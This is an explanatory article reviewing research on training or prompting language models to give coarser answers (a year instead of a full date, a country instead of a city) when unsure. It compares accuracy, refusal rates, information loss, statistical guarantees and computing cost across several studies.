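The decade scores best under Ellinger and Groh's method, which seems about right for a model with a fair idea of her generation. Both the penalty and the starting span could be set differently. If we start from a span of 100 years instead of 1,000, a year is worth 0.44 and the threshold for naming the day falls to 72%. The method also penalizes a date that is one day off as heavily as one in the wrong century.

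### Fewer errors, partly through refusals

On people held back from training, accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. Accuracy here includes coarser answers, as long as they are correct. The published scores also reveal how often each model was wrong and how often it gave no answer:

| Model | Questions | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
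| LFM | Dates | 14% | 56% | 86% | 14% | 30% |
| Ministral | Dates | 38% | 70% | 61% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen | Dates | 61% | 70% | 39% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemma | Dates | 50% | 63% | 48% | 36% | 2% |
| LFM | Places | 31% | 48% | 65% | 8% | 44% |
| Ministral | Places | 44% | 32% | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen | Places | 40% | 65% | 59% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma | Places | 59% | 61% | 40% | 39% | 0% |

Before training, the models almost always answered. Afterwards, the three smaller ones made far fewer errors, but much of the improvement came from declining to answer. In the most extreme case, Ministral stopped answering most questions about places and got fewer right than before.

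Its score on places still went up, because the scoring subtracted a point for each error and nothing for a refusal. Without that penalty, all four models scored lower on places after training, and Qwen scored lower on dates too. So whether the training succeeded depends a lot on how much harm we think a wrong answer does.

A much simpler policy would be to shorten every date to the year, whatever the model's confidence. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with the single level of coarseness that gave the best score on the test questions, a generous choice because they picked it after seeing the results. For dates this was the century for LFM and the year for the others. For places it was the country, except for Gemma, which did best with no coarsening at all. These are the average scores per question:

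| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: trained | Dates: best fixed level | Places: untrained | Places: trained | Places: best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The three smaller models scored higher than the fixed level in all six comparisons, but only three differences were statistically clear: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. The fixed level keeps the original model's refusals unchanged, so it rarely declines to answer. A fairer baseline would shorten every date to the year and also decline when the sampled years disagree. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right level of detail and how much from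 refusing.

### The largest model gained least

Gemma would have scored better on dates if a program had shortened them all to just the year. Training did not improve its answers on places, but asking it to give only the detail it was confident about, and to say "I don't know" if it couldn't answer even broadly, raised its score on places from 0.19 to 0.33.

The training examples may explain this. "I don't know" was the right response in about 22% of LFM's examples on people but only 2% of Gemma's, because Gemma's 20 answers nearly always agreed on something. Gemma therefore learned to nearly always give an answer. On new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or owns a building, it declined to answer about half the time before training and 3% of the time after. Right answers rose from 25% to 36%, but wrong ones rose from 24% to 61%.

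Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 16 of 20 answers to match encouraged the model to answer despite disagreement. On their development questions about dates, values shared by all 20 of Gemma's answers scored better than those shared by 16. They did not train a model with the stricter rule, so this remains a guess. They also did only one main training run per model, and Gemma is far smaller than the leading models. This evidence is too limited to show whether the method helps those models, which may need a stricter threshold or only a good instruction.

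### Coarser claims in a long answer

A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and doubtful about others in the same sentence. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, handle this with a method called selective abstraction, which leaves the model as it is and edits its answers:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into claims.
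3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, such as "3 March 1920", "March 1920", "1920", "the 1920s" and "the 20th century", and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
4. The model writes a new text from the claims that remain.

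To measure how much information this loses, the researchers ask how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. For a claim about a person, with N people in all and n people of whom the claim would be true,

information = 1 − log n / log N.

Both counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing a doubtful "born in London" with "born in England" loses only 0.11 units, while deleting it loses all 0.39.

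The measure is rough. When an AI system with web access estimated the same counts independently, the resulting figures for retained information were within 0.05 of those based on Wikidata only about half the time. The measure also treats false claims the same as true ones, so removing a made-up birthday counts as losing information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact questions. As the threshold rises, an answer keeps less information and a smaller share of its claims is unsupported. They plotted the unsupported share against the information kept and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Making doubtful claims coarser instead of deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

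Most of this advantage doesn't depend on the series of coarser versions. The full method's area was on average only 7% to 8% smaller than when the model rewrote each doubtful claim in one go. The important step seems to be letting the model replace a doubtful claim with a weaker one.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) choose the threshold using a method with a mathematical guarantee.

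They had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added the most similar ones until the set covered 20 of the 100 answers, then 30, and so on. For each set, GPT-4o wrote a claim that fitted every answer in it and, ideally, none outside it. This produced a series of increasingly vague claims about each question.

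The researchers then took half of their questions, whose correct answers they had, and measured how often the claims were wrong at each level of vagueness. A statistical test picks out the levels that satisfy

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 20% and α = 10%, for example, we can be at least 90% confident that no more than 20% of answers to new questions will be wrong. The method met its targets on the other half of the questions for both SimpleQA and real Google searches.

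The guarantee applies to the average across answers, so a particular answer may have less than an 80% chance of being right, and the errors could all fall on obscure people. It also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the level. Goren and colleagues, who choose their threshold in a similar way, found that it controlled errors less well when they set it on LongFact and applied it to biographies. The guarantee doesn't cover usefulness either, since a system could satisfy almost any limit on errors by always answering "on Earth" when asked where someone was born.

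Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to rewrite claims for a requested level of certainty. This raised the factual precision of biographies, although the training data contained no biographies. Without the fine-tuning, the model didn't reliably follow the request and often just replaced a name with "someone".

### Letting the user set the level

Users may want different levels of factual accuracy for a bedtime story and a medical question. In *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user adds a percentage to the request, such as 90%, and the model should write a biography in which at least that share of the facts is correct.

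To make training examples, the researchers had Mistral 7B write biographies and estimate the probability that each fact was true. They removed the least probable facts until the share of correct facts, checked against Wikipedia, reached the target. GPT-4 then joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. The method deletes doubtful details instead of making them coarser, so a model unsure of Tveskog's birthday would learn to leave out her birth rather than give the decade.

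The trained model met the request more often, but still not often:

| Requested share of correct facts | Original model, no request | Original model, with request | Trained model, with request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Each figure is the percentage of 183 biographies that reached the requested share. The trained model met the request more often when asked for 100% than when asked for 90%, even though a perfect biography would satisfy both. It probably wrote much shorter biographies for the 100% request, and those are easier to get entirely right. About three-quarters of the biographies written for that request still contained at least one unsupported fact. A user who asks for 100% and gets a confident paragraph might reasonably assume that all of it is true, so a control this unreliable could do more harm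 than having none.

### True but useless

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, their model sensibly changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative and isn't a coarser version of the date. With selective abstraction at its strictest, a biography of the film director George Cukor ended by describing him as "an older adult" at the end of his life.

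Scores can encourage empty answers. Ellinger and Groh also ranked answers by a simple rule that puts any correct answer above a wrong one or a refusal. Under this rule, a fixed reply such as "the book was written by an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. Reward models might not penalize such replies either, since they tend to score broad, vague answers highly. A score needs to give empty answers no credit, as the information measure does for "she was a person".

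Some evidence suggests that less extreme coarsening leaves answers useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 pairs of original and coarser answers, without showing it which was which. It judged each pair three times, and the majority favoured the coarser answer as more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority judgement on 25.

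For GPT-5.2, however, the original answer won 12 to 3. Often the two versions were about equally accurate, but the original was more detailed or better organised. This is compatible with GPT-5.2's large gain over deletion, because a coarser claim can be much better than no claim and still worse than the original. Caution helps less when a model makes few errors, so a threshold that suits a weak model may make a strong model's answers worse.

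### When only the exact value will do

A genealogist filling in a family tree needs Tveskog's full date of birth, so "1931" isn't enough. But the year alone is still better than a false date, because the genealogist can see what is missing and look it up in a parish register. Other questions have no useful coarser answer. A quotation made less specific is no longer a quotation, and if someone asks for a paper's title in order to find it, "a paper about deep learning" is hardly better than a refusal.

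A coarser answer also doesn't show why the detail is missing. "Born in 1958" may mean that the model had no information about the day or that it treated the day as unimportant. Ellinger and Groh point out that a hedged answer such as "probably 10 March 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. They suggest combining coarser answers with hedging. A model could write that Bils was born in 1958 and add that it isn't sure of the day, which takes only a few more words.

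### Errors that the model repeats

None of these methods can catch a mistake that the model makes confidently. The chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893. All 20 of Gemma's answers put his birth in 1898, so training taught it to drop the made-up day and reply "1898", which is still wrong but looks more careful than the full date did.

The biography of Cukor has a similar problem. At a threshold of 75, selective abstraction reduced his false birthday to "the 1890s", which is correct, but kept the false statement that he died on 11 August 1993 at the age of 94. He died in January 1983. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, originally quoted a Dr. Robert Heimann. At a threshold of 90, the answer no longer included the quotation but still linked him to the charity. If the model made up the man as well as his remark, the more cautious text still presents him as real.

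The number of such errors that survive depends on how well the confidence ratings separate true claims from false ones. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, Goren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74, near the bottom of the range that Yona, Geva and Matias considered too low for deciding when to abstain. Asking the same model whether each claim was true or false, and using the probability of "true" as the rating, gave an AUROC of 0.35, which is worse than chance. Gong and colleagues used that kind of rating to choose which facts to delete, which could help explain their modest results, although it may have worked better with the different model they used.

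A weak confidence signal does less harm when the model can give a coarser answer instead of abstaining. If the model has low confidence in a correct birthday, it can still give the year, whereas abstaining would omit the whole date. Abstention has also proved hard to teach. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports inconclusive results from reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model.

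### The cost of rewriting

Selective abstraction has to split, rate and rewrite every answer. Goren and colleagues timed it on ten biographies, running the rewriting of different claims in parallel:

| Model | Method | Average time | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary answer | 109 seconds | 80.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | More reasoning | 231 seconds | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Selective abstraction, threshold 80 | 281 seconds | 64.2% |
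| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary answer | 9 seconds | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | More reasoning | 89 seconds | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Selective abstraction, threshold 80 | 80 seconds | 63.9% |

The extra time reduced unsupported claims more than letting the model reason for longer did. The answers also lost detail, with the larger model's keeping 76% of their information and the smaller model's only 36%. Even the edited answers were mostly unsupported, so they aren't reliable without checking.

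Fine-tuning shifts the extra computation to training. Ellinger and Groh's fine-tuned models answer each question once, while DRAG in their tests needed 20 answers and then had to combine them. On dates, the fine-tuned LFM and Ministral scored clearly higher than DRAG, and the fine-tuned Qwen scored about the same. On places, DRAG was clearly better than fine-tuning for Ministral, whose fine-tuned version had learned to decline most of those questions.
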